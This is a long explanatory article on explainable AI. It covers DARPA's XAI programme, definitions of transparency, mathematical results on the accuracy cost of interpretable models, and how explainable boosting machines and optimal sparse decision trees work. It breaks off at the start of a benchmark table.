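# Explainable AI: the aim of accurate and comprehensible models, and the ways its methods are classified

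## What explainable AI set out to do

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is machine-learning research that tries to make accurate models understandable to the people who use them. Some methods build models that a person can read directly. Others leave an unreadable model as it is and explain it afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) dates the work to at least the early 1990s. Much of the vocabulary, and a widely reproduced picture of the problem, come from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Different researchers classify the methods by the size of the model, by how the explanation is extracted, or by the type of model.

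### Models, features and accuracy

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning a description of a case into a prediction. A computer derives the rule from past cases, so no programmer has to write it. The description consists of features, which for a loan applicant might be income, debts and missed payments. The target is what the model has to predict, in this case whether the applicant will repay. In *Terminology*, Molnar describes the prediction as the model's guess at the target.

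During training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the past cases. A large enough model can achieve this by memorising them, so developers hold back some cases at random as test cases and count how often the finished model gets these right. In what follows, accuracy means accuracy on the test cases. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the training and test cases come from the same pool, so a good test score does not guarantee that the model will be accurate if the world has changed since, or if it changes because people act on the model's predictions.

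One of the simplest kinds of model is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions. The following tree for the loan problem is invented. It has four questions and five endpoints, or leaves:

- Missed a payment last year, and debts exceed 40% of income: will default.
- Missed a payment, debts are lower, more than two years in the same job: will repay.
- Missed a payment, debts are lower, two years or less in the job: will default.
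- No missed payment, and savings cover three instalments: will repay.
- No missed payment, and savings do not cover them: will default.

A clerk can check any decision in under a minute. She can also see that the model as a whole is flawed because it leaves out the size of the loan.

In a neural network for the same job, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output goes to the units of the next layer. With ten features, two layers of 100 units and one final output, the network has 11,301 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Anyone with the file can print all of them, but hardly any can be interpreted on its own. Following one applicant through the network takes more than eleven thousand multiplications and additions, and the result gives the clerk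 a probability without a reason for it.

The tree is a transparent model, meaning that its structure can serve as its explanation. The network is an opaque model, or black box. Rudin notes that people use "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. Here, only complexity makes a model opaque, so the five-leaf tree would still be transparent if a bank kept it secret.

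### Why early systems could print their reasoning

DARPA presented the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems worked by logical inference on symbols that people could more or less read. Programmers had entered the knowledge as rules, so a system could list the rules it had applied, in order, and that list was a record of the actual computation. A learned model can't produce such a list. Training produces an internal representation of the world that suits the prediction task, but nothing in training requires the parts of that representation to match words a person would use. The early systems were more legible, but DARPA described them as expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, also concede that these lists of rules fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner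 workings is not in itself a usable explanation.

### The aim as DARPA stated it

DARPA planned a four-year programme from May 2017 to 2021, with eighteen months of demonstrations and thirty months of comparative evaluation. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two goals. The techniques should produce more explainable models while keeping "a high level of learning performance", meaning prediction accuracy, and they should enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems they work with.

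DARPA aimed for a high level of accuracy but did not promise that explainable models would be as accurate as less explainable ones. It wanted to give developers a range of design options, including understandable models even when their performance was less than optimal.

Gunning and Aha define appropriate trust as a user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. Their typical user is an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in a mass of video and text, including many false alarms. An explanation should help her reject the false alarms, so one that makes her feel better about every item has failed, even if she likes it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the programme's manager, illustrates the hoped-for change with a picture of a cat. The existing system reports "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The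 new system would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws and point to a telling feature in the image, so that the user knows why it succeeded here and when it will fail.

Inspecting a model cannot show whether it meets that second half of the goal. Gunning and Aha write that automatic measurement would be convenient, but only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps. The evaluation plan therefore compared users who had full explanations with users who had partial ones or none, and with users of a standard system that offered no explanations. One team, at SRI International, reported early gains in task performance.

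### A chart without data

The programme's best-known picture is a chart of learning performance (vertical axis) against explainability (horizontal axis). Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is at the high-performance, low-explainability end, and decision trees are at the opposite end. Other techniques are scattered between them, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The chart gives the impression that a technique must be less accurate to be easier to understand.

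The graph of accuracy against explainability was not based on measurements. Gunning's slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha call the whole graph notional. Rudin, who objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high, complains that the figure "was not generated by any data" and that neither axis has a scale. Without a dataset or units, a reader cannot tell whether accuracy drops by half a percentage point or by twenty points between a neural network and a decision tree. She also asks what a fair version would plot. Comparing a tree-building algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would compare two eras of research as much as two levels of explainability.

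The text around the chart makes a weaker claim than the chart does. DARPA wrote in 2016 that there "is" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" such a tension. The chart is best read as an illustration of a conjecture. The conjecture was a reasonable one to start a research programme with, but the chart is not evidence for the trade-off.

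### Three strategies

DARPA outlined three ways to increase explainability while keeping accuracy high, and warned that none of its examples was a complete solution.

**Deep explanation** keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that it produces something a person can follow. The call's example was *Generating Visual Explanations*, in which Hendricks, Akata and Rohrbach (2016) trained a network to write a sentence justifying the identification of a bird in a photograph. Ordinary captions describe whatever is in the picture, but the researchers changed the training objective to reward details that distinguish the species from others. Gunning's slides illustrate the intended kind of explanation with a bird identified as a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown.

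Hendricks and colleagues trained their system to write sentences that fit the particular image and pick out its class. A sentence can read well and meet both criteria even if the classifier relied on something else, such as the tree trunk behind the bird. Another team in the programme, at Raytheon BBN, tried to address this problem by matching individual units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that a sentence about a bicycle would start from the units that had been active.

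**Interpretable models** replace the opaque model with a transparent one. For this approach, DARPA pointed to the rule lists in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015). A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. Their list for survival on the *Titanic* has four lines. Adult men had a 21% chance of surviving. Among the remaining passengers, the chance was 44% for those in third class, 96% for those in first class and 88% for everyone else.

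Letham and colleagues applied their method to predicting stroke, using the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and more than 4,000 candidate features, mostly drugs and diagnoses. The method searched for short lists of rules that fit the data and produced one with seven lines. The first line gives patients over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body a 58.9% risk of stroke within a year. Patients over 70 whom no earlier line covers are given a risk of 8.7%.

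They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUC | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-line rule list | 0.756 | Yes |
| CHADS₂, a score doctors add up by hand | 0.721 | Yes |
| CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm | 0.704 | Yes, if small |
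| Random forest | 0.774 | No |
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 | No |

The readable list scored 0.018 below the forest but 0.052 above the standard decision tree, so on this problem the choice among readable models mattered more than the choice between readable and unreadable ones. Averaging over many lists, shown in the last row, closed the whole gap with the forest, but Letham and colleagues acknowledge that the average is no longer interpretable. They tested their own method on a single dataset, so the comparison shows that the slope in DARPA's chart can be shallow, but not that it usually is.

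**Model induction** experiments on an opaque model from outside, without changing it. DARPA's example was a system by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. It takes a single prediction, observes how small changes to the input affect the model's output, and fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to the results. Suppose the neural network above turns down a loan applicant. The system generates several hundred near-copies of her application, with slightly higher debts or slightly lower savings, and runs each through the network. The fitted sum might then show that debts count most for applicants like her. The system doesn't need access to the network's 11,301 numbers, so it works on almost any model.

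### Where an explanation comes from and how far it reaches

A rule list is its own explanation. The weighted sum for the loan applicant is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) draws the line in the same place: either the predictive model explains itself or somebody builds one or more explainers on top of it. Post-hoc methods are not only for opaque models, though. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, gives the example of permutation feature importance, which anyone can compute for a decision tree too. (The method shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much worse the predictions get.)

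Some post-hoc methods are model-specific because they use the internals of one family of models, such as the units of a neural network. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs. A later chapter of the same book, *Methods Overview*, divides model-agnostic methods into local methods, which explain one prediction, and global methods, which explain the model's behaviour as a whole. Confusing local and global explanations causes problems. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. The map is strictly local, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

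The weighted sum is also a feature attribution, because it scores each feature's contribution to the prediction. It is a surrogate model too, meaning a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Surrogates can also be global, such as a five-leaf tree fitted to the network's predictions for all applicants. Deriving a readable tree or set of rules from a trained opaque model in this way is called extraction.

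Fidelity measures how well a surrogate imitates another model. It is the share of cases where the two give the same output. Fidelity is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the tree agrees with the network on 95 out of 100 applicants, its fidelity is 95%, even if the network is wrong about a third of them.

### What "transparent" can mean

So far, a transparent model has meant one that a person can read. Lipton divided this idea into three properties.

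The strictest form of transparency is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind, or at least work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. This depends on the model's size, measured in leaves, rules, weights or parameters. The invented loan tree meets this standard easily. A tree with ten levels of questions may have 1,024 leaves. A person can still follow any single prediction by answering only ten questions, but nobody can survey the whole tree, so whether it is simulatable depends on which of these is required. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. So it makes little sense to call a type of model transparent, as DARPA's chart did, without stating its size.

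Decomposability concerns a model's parts more than the whole. Every input, parameter and calculation should have a meaning that a person can grasp, as each question in the loan tree does. Lipton warns that even these meanings can be less reliable than they look. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In a flu forecast, the weight on vaccination is easy to read, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

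Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process, not the finished model. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that deep networks have no such guarantee, and that people have none of the three kinds of transparency he describes.

Later writers have kept Lipton's three terms but changed their meanings slightly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey with the same title as DARPA's call, treats them as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems too simple, because a person can easily calculate a weighted sum of three unlabeled columns by hand without knowing what any of them means. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies its models by Lipton's terms, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it applies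 algorithmic transparency to the path from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to the training procedure. When a paper calls its model transparent, it helps to check which meaning is intended.

### Two questions for the evidence

It is an open question whether making a model transparent enough for a person to read must reduce its accuracy, and if so, by how much and on which problems. DARPA's chart was based on an assumed answer, but only proofs and measurements can settle the question.

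Post-hoc explanations do not reduce accuracy, as Lipton observes, because the opaque model stays in use unchanged. But an explanation tuned to satisfy its audience can be plausible and wrong. Evaluations should therefore check whether explanations are true to the model they describe and whether the people who receive them can use them.

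## Mathematical results on the cost of comprehensibility

Restricting a program to models that people can read can never improve its fit to the training data, because the program could also find any of those models in the larger class it would otherwise choose from. This is the simplest argument for a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. But accuracy concerns new cases, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) shows that the argument does not establish whether the restriction reduces accuracy on them.

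They avoid defining interpretability. They assume that somebody has already judged whether each model is interpretable for the task and audience, and that the program picks the interpretable model with the fewest training mistakes. Their conclusions hold for any definition that sorts models into these two groups, such as a limit on the number of leaves in a tree or non-zero weights in a sum.

### Approximation error and estimation error

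A model's error rate on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class, the one a program would pick with unlimited data. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample. A smaller class cannot have a lower approximation error, but it often has a lower estimation error because it contains fewer models that fit the sample by chance.

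Suppose the best model in the large class is wrong on 10% of new cases, and the best model in the small, readable class is wrong on 12%. With a small sample, the program might choose a model with an error rate five points above the best in the large class, but only one point above the best in the readable class. The readable model would then be more accurate, with 13% errors against 15%. With a huge sample, the program finds nearly the best model in either class, so the readable model's error rate is about two points higher.

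Under a standard bound, if a class contains N models and there are n training cases, then with 95% probability every model's training error is within √((ln N + ln 40) / 2n) of its true error rate. For 1,000 cases, the bound is 7.8 percentage points in a class of 5,000 models and 21.9 points in a class of 10⁴⁰. For a million cases, it falls to 0.25 and 0.69 points. The estimation error is at most twice the bound and can be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

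For infinite classes, Dziugaite and colleagues replace ln N with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. When the training cases far outnumber the VC dimension of the large class, restricting the choice to the small class barely reduces estimation error, and any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy. With less data, the restriction may help, hurt or make no difference. The small class also loses some of its advantage if the large class contains an almost perfect model, because the large class's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

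More data cannot reduce a high approximation error. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and the target is "yes" when an odd number of the features are "yes". A decision tree that checks at most nine features per case always leaves at least one unchecked, and the answer depends on that feature, so the tree is right half the time. Only the complete tree, with 1,024 leaves, is always right. Yet a person can state the correct rule in one sentence and apply it by counting. The loss of accuracy is as large as possible for short trees and zero for a class of models that includes counting rules, so a claim about how much accuracy is lost by requiring comprehensible models means little unless it specifies the class of models.

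Requiring a readable model can also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas with three alternatives, such as "(A and B), or (C and not D), or (E and F)". If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good formula of this form, even when one fits the data perfectly. But every such formula is equivalent to a list of three-part conditions, all of which must hold. With 100 features there are 200³, or 8 million, possible conditions, and a program can efficiently find a list that works. The short formula and its long equivalent make identical predictions, so in principle readability doesn't reduce accuracy, but someone who insists on a short formula may have to settle for a worse one.

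The main restriction in this analysis is that the judgment of whether a model is comprehensible must not depend on the training data. But analysts often train a model, look at it and then decide whether it makes sense. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### When many models are almost equally good

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a paper on trade-offs in machine learning, states that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The obvious way to check is to search for a model that is both, but the search can be very slow. A group at Duke University has tried to work out when such a model is likely to exist before anyone has found it.

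The starting point is the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one. If the best model is wrong on 20% of the cases and the margin is one percentage point, every model with an error of 21% or less belongs to the set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it to describe how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. If 100 models out of 100,000 belong to the set, the ratio is 0.1%.

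Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, first show that if the small class contains at least one model that is near-optimal on new cases, the simple model with the lowest training error will probably do nearly as well on them. Nobody needs to know which model is the near-optimal one. Since it is a single fixed model, its training error will probably be close to its true error. The model with the lowest training error must fit the training data at least as well, and since the small class has few members, this good fit is unlikely to be luck.

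With 10,000 training cases, 5,000 simple models and a margin of one percentage point, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the best-fitting simple model's training error is at most 2.5 points above the true error of the best model in the large class. Its error on new cases may be another 2.6 points higher, so the simple model should make at most about five points more errors than the best complicated one. This guarantee is loose, since many disputes about accuracy concern smaller differences. With a million training cases, the limit falls to about 1.4 points, most of which is the margin.

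The guarantee requires the small class to contain a near-optimal model, which nobody can check directly because it depends on error rates in data not yet seen. The Rashomon ratio, the fraction r of the large class that is near-optimal, can be used to estimate how likely the small class is to contain one. Suppose the small class behaves like K random draws from the large one. Each draw misses the near-optimal models with probability 1 − r, so the chance that all K draws miss is (1 − r)^K, or slightly less if no model can be drawn twice. If one model in a thousand is near-optimal (r = 0.001) and K = 5,000, this chance is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the small class almost certainly contains a near-optimal model.

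Semenova and colleagues give similar figures for a large class of 100,000 models. If 0.1% of them are near-optimal, 5,156 simple models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, and if 5% are, 104 are enough.

### Testing the random-draw assumption

Readable models are not chosen at random, and Semenova and colleagues call their own example "artificial". They defend it as a rough approximation of a small class of models spread fairly evenly through a large one. Their measurements make it possible to test how rough this approximation is.

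They estimated Rashomon ratios for decision trees with seven levels of questions on 38 public data sets, with a margin of five points. The ratios they describe as large are around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, or 10⁻³⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁰ as fractions. For random draws to have a 99% chance of including a near-optimal tree, the small class would need roughly 10⁴⁰ members. But 20 yes-or-no features give only about 116,000 complete trees with four leaves. If these behaved like random draws, the chance that even one was near-optimal would be about one in 10³⁴.

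Simple models do far better than the random-draw calculation predicts. On the data sets with the largest ratios, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and the decision-tree algorithm CART came within about five points of random forests and other complicated models on the training data. The calculation would have predicted that simple models fail on these data sets, so it cannot explain why they work.

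Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how the ratio counts models. A complete seven-level tree has 128 leaves, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label them "yes" or "no". Nearly all of these labelings are nonsense that no training algorithm would produce, but they all count towards the size of the class. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that a class with too many models makes the ratio look artificially small. The ratio may still help to compare data sets, but it isn't the r in the lottery calculation.

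A second theorem does not rely on random draws. It requires that every near-optimal complicated model have a simple model close to it, and that the loss, meaning the penalty for a wrong prediction, change smoothly as a model changes. A simple model close to a good one then has nearly the same loss. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain many well-separated complicated models, it must also contain at least as many simple ones.

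This picture is more believable, but it depends mostly on the first requirement. Trees can approximate many functions if they have enough leaves. One of the approximation results the paper collects covers functions that, like decision trees, are constant on each of N pieces. For reasonably smooth targets with d features, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten features, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many pieces. The nearby simple model may therefore be a tree with thousands of leaves, which nobody can read as a whole. Measuring error by counting mistakes also fails the smoothness requirement, since a tiny change in a model's score can flip a prediction from right to wrong.

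Among the 38 data sets, Semenova and colleagues found that the algorithms performed similarly whenever the ratio was large. The algorithms also performed similarly on some data sets with small ratios, so similar performance only hints at a large ratio. Still, if five very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, it is worth looking for a readable model that matches it. Training five standard models takes much less computing than an exhaustive search for the best small tree.

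### Noisy data

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, argues that accurate simple models exist for many data sets because the outcome being predicted is partly random. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on events that no record contains, such as whether a job offer comes through. The argument has four steps, the third of which concerns the analyst's behaviour.

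Noise first makes a model's mistakes more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and noise flips each true label with probability 20%, the model's error rate rises to 26%. This includes the old mistakes whose labels did not flip and the previously correct predictions whose labels did. When a mistake counts as one and a correct prediction as zero, the variance is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

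Higher variance makes training error a less reliable estimate of the error on new cases. The main term in the paper's bound on the gap between the two grows with the square root of the variance. In the example, that term grows by 46% if everything else stays the same.

The analyst then notices the gap in a validation test and switches to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, validation favoured shallower trees. Finally, near-optimal models make up a larger share of the simpler class, because adding a level to a tree multiplies the number of bad trees faster than the number of good ones. The researchers observed on 19 data sets that this share fell as complexity grew, and they proved it for decision trees under two assumptions.

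The paper describes both assumptions as typically satisfied in practice, but one of them is quite restrictive. It requires each leaf in every near-optimal tree to classify more cases correctly than incorrectly, by at least the margin times the total number of cases. With a margin of 5%, the difference in each leaf must be at least 5% of all cases, so a tree can have at most 20 leaves. A complete tree of five levels has 32, so at that margin the proof covers only trees of up to four levels, although the measurements go up to seven.

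There is a cleaner proof for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Random noise in the features has the same effect as a stronger penalty, which shrinks the class of models under consideration and raises the Rashomon ratio. This proof does not cover noise in the target, which is the subject of the four-step argument.

The authors conclude that black boxes are not likely to be more accurate in fields such as criminal justice and health care, but their theorems do not prove this. They say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments". Also, a simpler class of models need not be readable. In their experiment with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, noise reduced the best number of trees, but a sum of 50 trees is still opaque even if it replaces a sum of 200. The result is still a good reason to expect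 a readable model to lose little accuracy when the outcome is hard to predict. It is a much weaker reason to expect this for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people can usually agree on the right answer.

### Putting a price on interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) propose a way to calculate how much accuracy is lost when readability does reduce it. They observe that people take in a model piece by piece, reading a weighted sum one weight at a time and a tree one question at a time. So they treat a model as the last in a series of steps, each changing one thing, and score how well the model at each step fits the data. A model is more interpretable if a shorter series leads to it, or if the intermediate models make sense themselves.

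A toy example estimates a child's age from standardised height and weight. The best model multiplies height by 2.12, subtracts 0.94 times weight, and has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the model is explained one coefficient at a time, starting with height gives an error of 1.13 at the first step. Starting with weight gives a first step that predicts heavier children are younger, with an error of 4.74, more than twice the 2.04 from ignoring both features.

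A person might require the first step to be the best possible model with one feature. That model uses height with a smaller weight and has an error of 0.42. If the second step can only add body weight, without changing height's weight, the final error is 0.39. Requiring a sensible first step therefore raises the final error from 0.25 to 0.39.

Repeating this for every level of interpretability produces a curve called the Pareto front. It consists of the models whose accuracy can't be improved without reducing their interpretability, or vice versa. Bertsimas and colleagues show how to compute points on this curve, although their method can miss some. The curve resembles DARPA's chart, but it has data, and both axes have units.

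The curve, however, depends on how interpretability is defined. A parameter in the framework sets how much the early steps matter compared with the number of steps. At one extreme, only the number of steps counts, and no two-step model is better than the one with an error of 0.25. At the other, the early steps take priority, and the model with an error of 0.39 becomes more interpretable than the one with 0.25. The loss of accuracy can therefore differ even for the same data and class of models. The errors in this toy example measure fit to the data at hand, so the loss may also be different on new cases. The paper provides a way to measure the loss but does not prove that it is always above zero.

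### Clustering with a small tree

The most precise theorems about how much comprehensibility worsens a model's results come from clustering, where a program sorts cases into groups without a target to predict. For example, a shop might divide its customers into k groups. In k-medians clustering, the program tries to minimise the total distance between the customers and the centres of their groups. In k-means clustering, it tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances.

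*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) studies groups defined by a decision tree, in which each question compares one feature with a threshold and each of the k leaves is one group. Anyone can then say why a customer belongs to a group, for example, because she is over 40 and spends less than £50 a month. But the best groups may have slanting borders that depend on several features at once, such as age and spending together. The price of explainability is the highest ratio, over all data sets, of the total cost of the best such tree to that of the best unrestricted grouping. The paper proves that, for two groups, a single well-chosen threshold keeps this ratio below a constant. Its bound for more groups grows with the depth of the tree.

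Later work has pinned down the price for k-medians almost exactly. According to *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023), it is at most 1 + H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). For ten groups:

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) ≈ 3.83

For any data, some tree with ten leaves has a total distance of at most 3.83 times the optimum. The bound is 2 for two groups and only about 8.5 for a thousand. A simple algorithm that places its thresholds at random achieves these bounds on average.

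The same paper also proves a lower bound by constructing data sets on which every tree has an objective value at least about ln k times the optimum, where k is the number of groups. No algorithm can therefore keep this ratio below a fixed constant as k grows. The bound is accurate only for large k, so it doesn't prove that a data set with ten groups can force a ratio of ln 10, or about 2.3.

The ratio is much higher for k-means. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) describes data sets for which it is at least of the order of k/log k, whichever tree is used. The centres are far apart, and every tree separates a substantial share of the points from their own centres. Those points are assigned to distant centres instead, and squaring the distances magnifies the penalty. The result leaves out a constant factor, so it gives no figure for ten groups, but between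 ten groups and a hundred, k/log k grows fivefold while ln k doubles.

Researchers have since studied the price of explainability for other clustering costs. *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (2021) gives nearly tight bounds for two of them, including k-centers, where the cost is the largest distance from any point to its centre rather than a total over all points. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) defines the price for a family of costs that raise distances to a power p, which includes k-medians (p = 1) and k-means (p = 2).

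These are all worst-case results for trees with exactly k leaves. If single-feature thresholds already separate a shop's customer types, the ratio is 1 and using a tree does not make the clustering worse. A tree with more leaves can follow a slanting border in small steps, so a reader willing to study a larger tree may get a lower ratio. The ratio compares distances within the data at hand, so a value of 3.83 does not measure how many more mistakes a readable model would make in predicting who repays a loan.

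Even when a good tree exists, a program may not find it. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* also shows that, if standard conjectures hold, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree within less than a factor of order ln k of the best one for a given data set. A shop that gets a poor ten-leaf tree from its software therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its customers are hard to describe simply or the software missed a better tree.

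## Benchmarks of transparent and opaque models

Researchers measure how much accuracy a transparent model loses on real data by training transparent and opaque models on the same cases and comparing them on cases held back from both. The result depends on which transparent model they choose. In the stroke study by Letham and colleagues, for example, a short rule list came much closer to the random forest's accuracy than a standard decision tree did. Two other kinds of transparent model, the explainable boosting machine and the optimal sparse tree, are designed to be both readable and accurate on tabular data.

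### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, was developed at Microsoft Research. It is a type of generalized additive model, or GAM, which statisticians introduced in the 1980s. In a linear model, every extra pound of debt counts the same. A GAM replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so debts can matter little up to a third of income and a great deal beyond it. As Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, explain, the EBM adds surfaces for some pairs of features:

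g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected value of the target, which for a yes-or-no target is the probability of "yes". β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for features i and j. The function g converts the prediction to a scale on which contributions can be added. For probabilities, that scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because adding probabilities could give a total above 100%.

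Suppose an EBM predicts whether loan applicants will default, and its constant is −2.0. For one applicant, the curve for missed payments gives +1.1, the curve for debts +0.6 and the curve for savings −0.3. The surface for debts and time in the job gives +0.2. The total is −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 40%. Without the contribution from missed payments, the total would be −1.5 and the probability 18%. A clerk can read each contribution off a graph. The model calculates its prediction from this same sum, so the explanation is exact.

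The curves come from boosting, which builds a model out of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. In ordinary boosting, a tree can use any of the features, and the sum of hundreds of such trees is opaque. When the program fits an EBM's curves, each tree can use only one feature. The program starts with flat curves, fits a shallow tree to the current errors using missed payments alone, and adds a small part of the tree's output to the curve for missed payments. It does the same for debts, savings and the other features, then returns to the first. The trees for one feature depend only on that feature, so they add up to a single stepped curve. The program can store this curve as a look-up table and discard the trees.

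Taking turns helps when features overlap. For example, applicants with high incomes tend to have more savings, and a program that always picked the most useful feature might attribute the whole pattern to income. Taking turns allows both curves to reflect part of it. The program also looks for pairs of features that together explain some of the remaining errors and fits a surface for each pair, usually drawn as a heat map. Finally, it repeats the fit on different subsamples of the data and averages the results, so a few unusual cases have less influence.

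An EBM's curves are easy to over-interpret. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models in the same Rashomon set, meaning models that predict about equally well, can have very different curves, for example when forecasting demand for shared bicycles. The curve for debts therefore shows how one model uses debts, and an equally accurate model might use them differently.

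Size can also make a model hard to understand. An EBM with 37 features has 37 curves and could have a surface for any of the 666 pairs of features. A reader can understand each part separately, which Lipton calls decomposability, but can hardly keep the whole model in mind.

The additive form also limits what an EBM can learn. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on data sets dominated by interactions among many features. An extreme case is a target that is "yes" when an odd number of features are "yes". The target is "yes" half the time for every value of a feature and every pair of values, so a model that fits only curves and pairwise surfaces can't predict it better than chance. Short decision trees also fail on it. An EBM can include terms for three or more features, but the standard graphs of the whole model don't show them.

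### How optimal sparse trees work

A standard tree-building algorithm such as CART is greedy: it picks the question that best separates the cases, repeats the search within each branch, and never revises an earlier question. Sometimes a first question that separates the cases slightly less well would have led to a smaller or more accurate tree.

An optimal-tree program instead searches for the tree with the lowest score on a stated formula. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the formula as the average loss on the training cases plus a constant C for each leaf. If the loss counts mistakes, this is:

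score = error rate + C × number of leaves

With C = 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. A tree with eight leaves and 10% error scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, so the program chooses the smaller tree. If the user lowers C to 0.001, the scores become 0.124 and 0.108, and the program chooses the larger one. C sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a smaller tree. At 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the predictions to be included.

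There are too many possible trees to check one by one, so the program uses bounds to rule out large groups of them. Once it has found the tree that scores 0.16, it can ignore every tree with 16 or more leaves, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.16. It also never needs to split a leaf that holds less than 1% of the cases, since a split could correct fewer than 1% of the predictions and would add at least 0.01 to the penalty.

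*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) presents a program of this kind, GOSDT. When it finishes, it has proved that no tree has a better score. If the user stops it early, it reports how far from the optimum its best tree could be. On Monk 2, a classic test problem, CART builds a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT builds one with nine. But the proof covers only the score on the training data, so it doesn't show that the tree will be more accurate on new cases than a greedy tree, let alone a random forest.

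The search also takes time. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best methods in 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes, provided the penalty kept the trees small. Numerical features such as income first have to be converted into yes-or-no features, one for each possible threshold.

A faster version, described in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), first trains a boosted model and uses it to guess which parts of the search to skip. On two data sets, one about criminal reoffending and one about credit risk, it generally reached the same accuracy as a commercial optimal-tree program in less time.

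### Additive models against boosted trees

XGBoost, a widely used program for ordinary boosting, is the opaque model usually compared with transparent ones on tabular data. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce the following AUC scores from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM.

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
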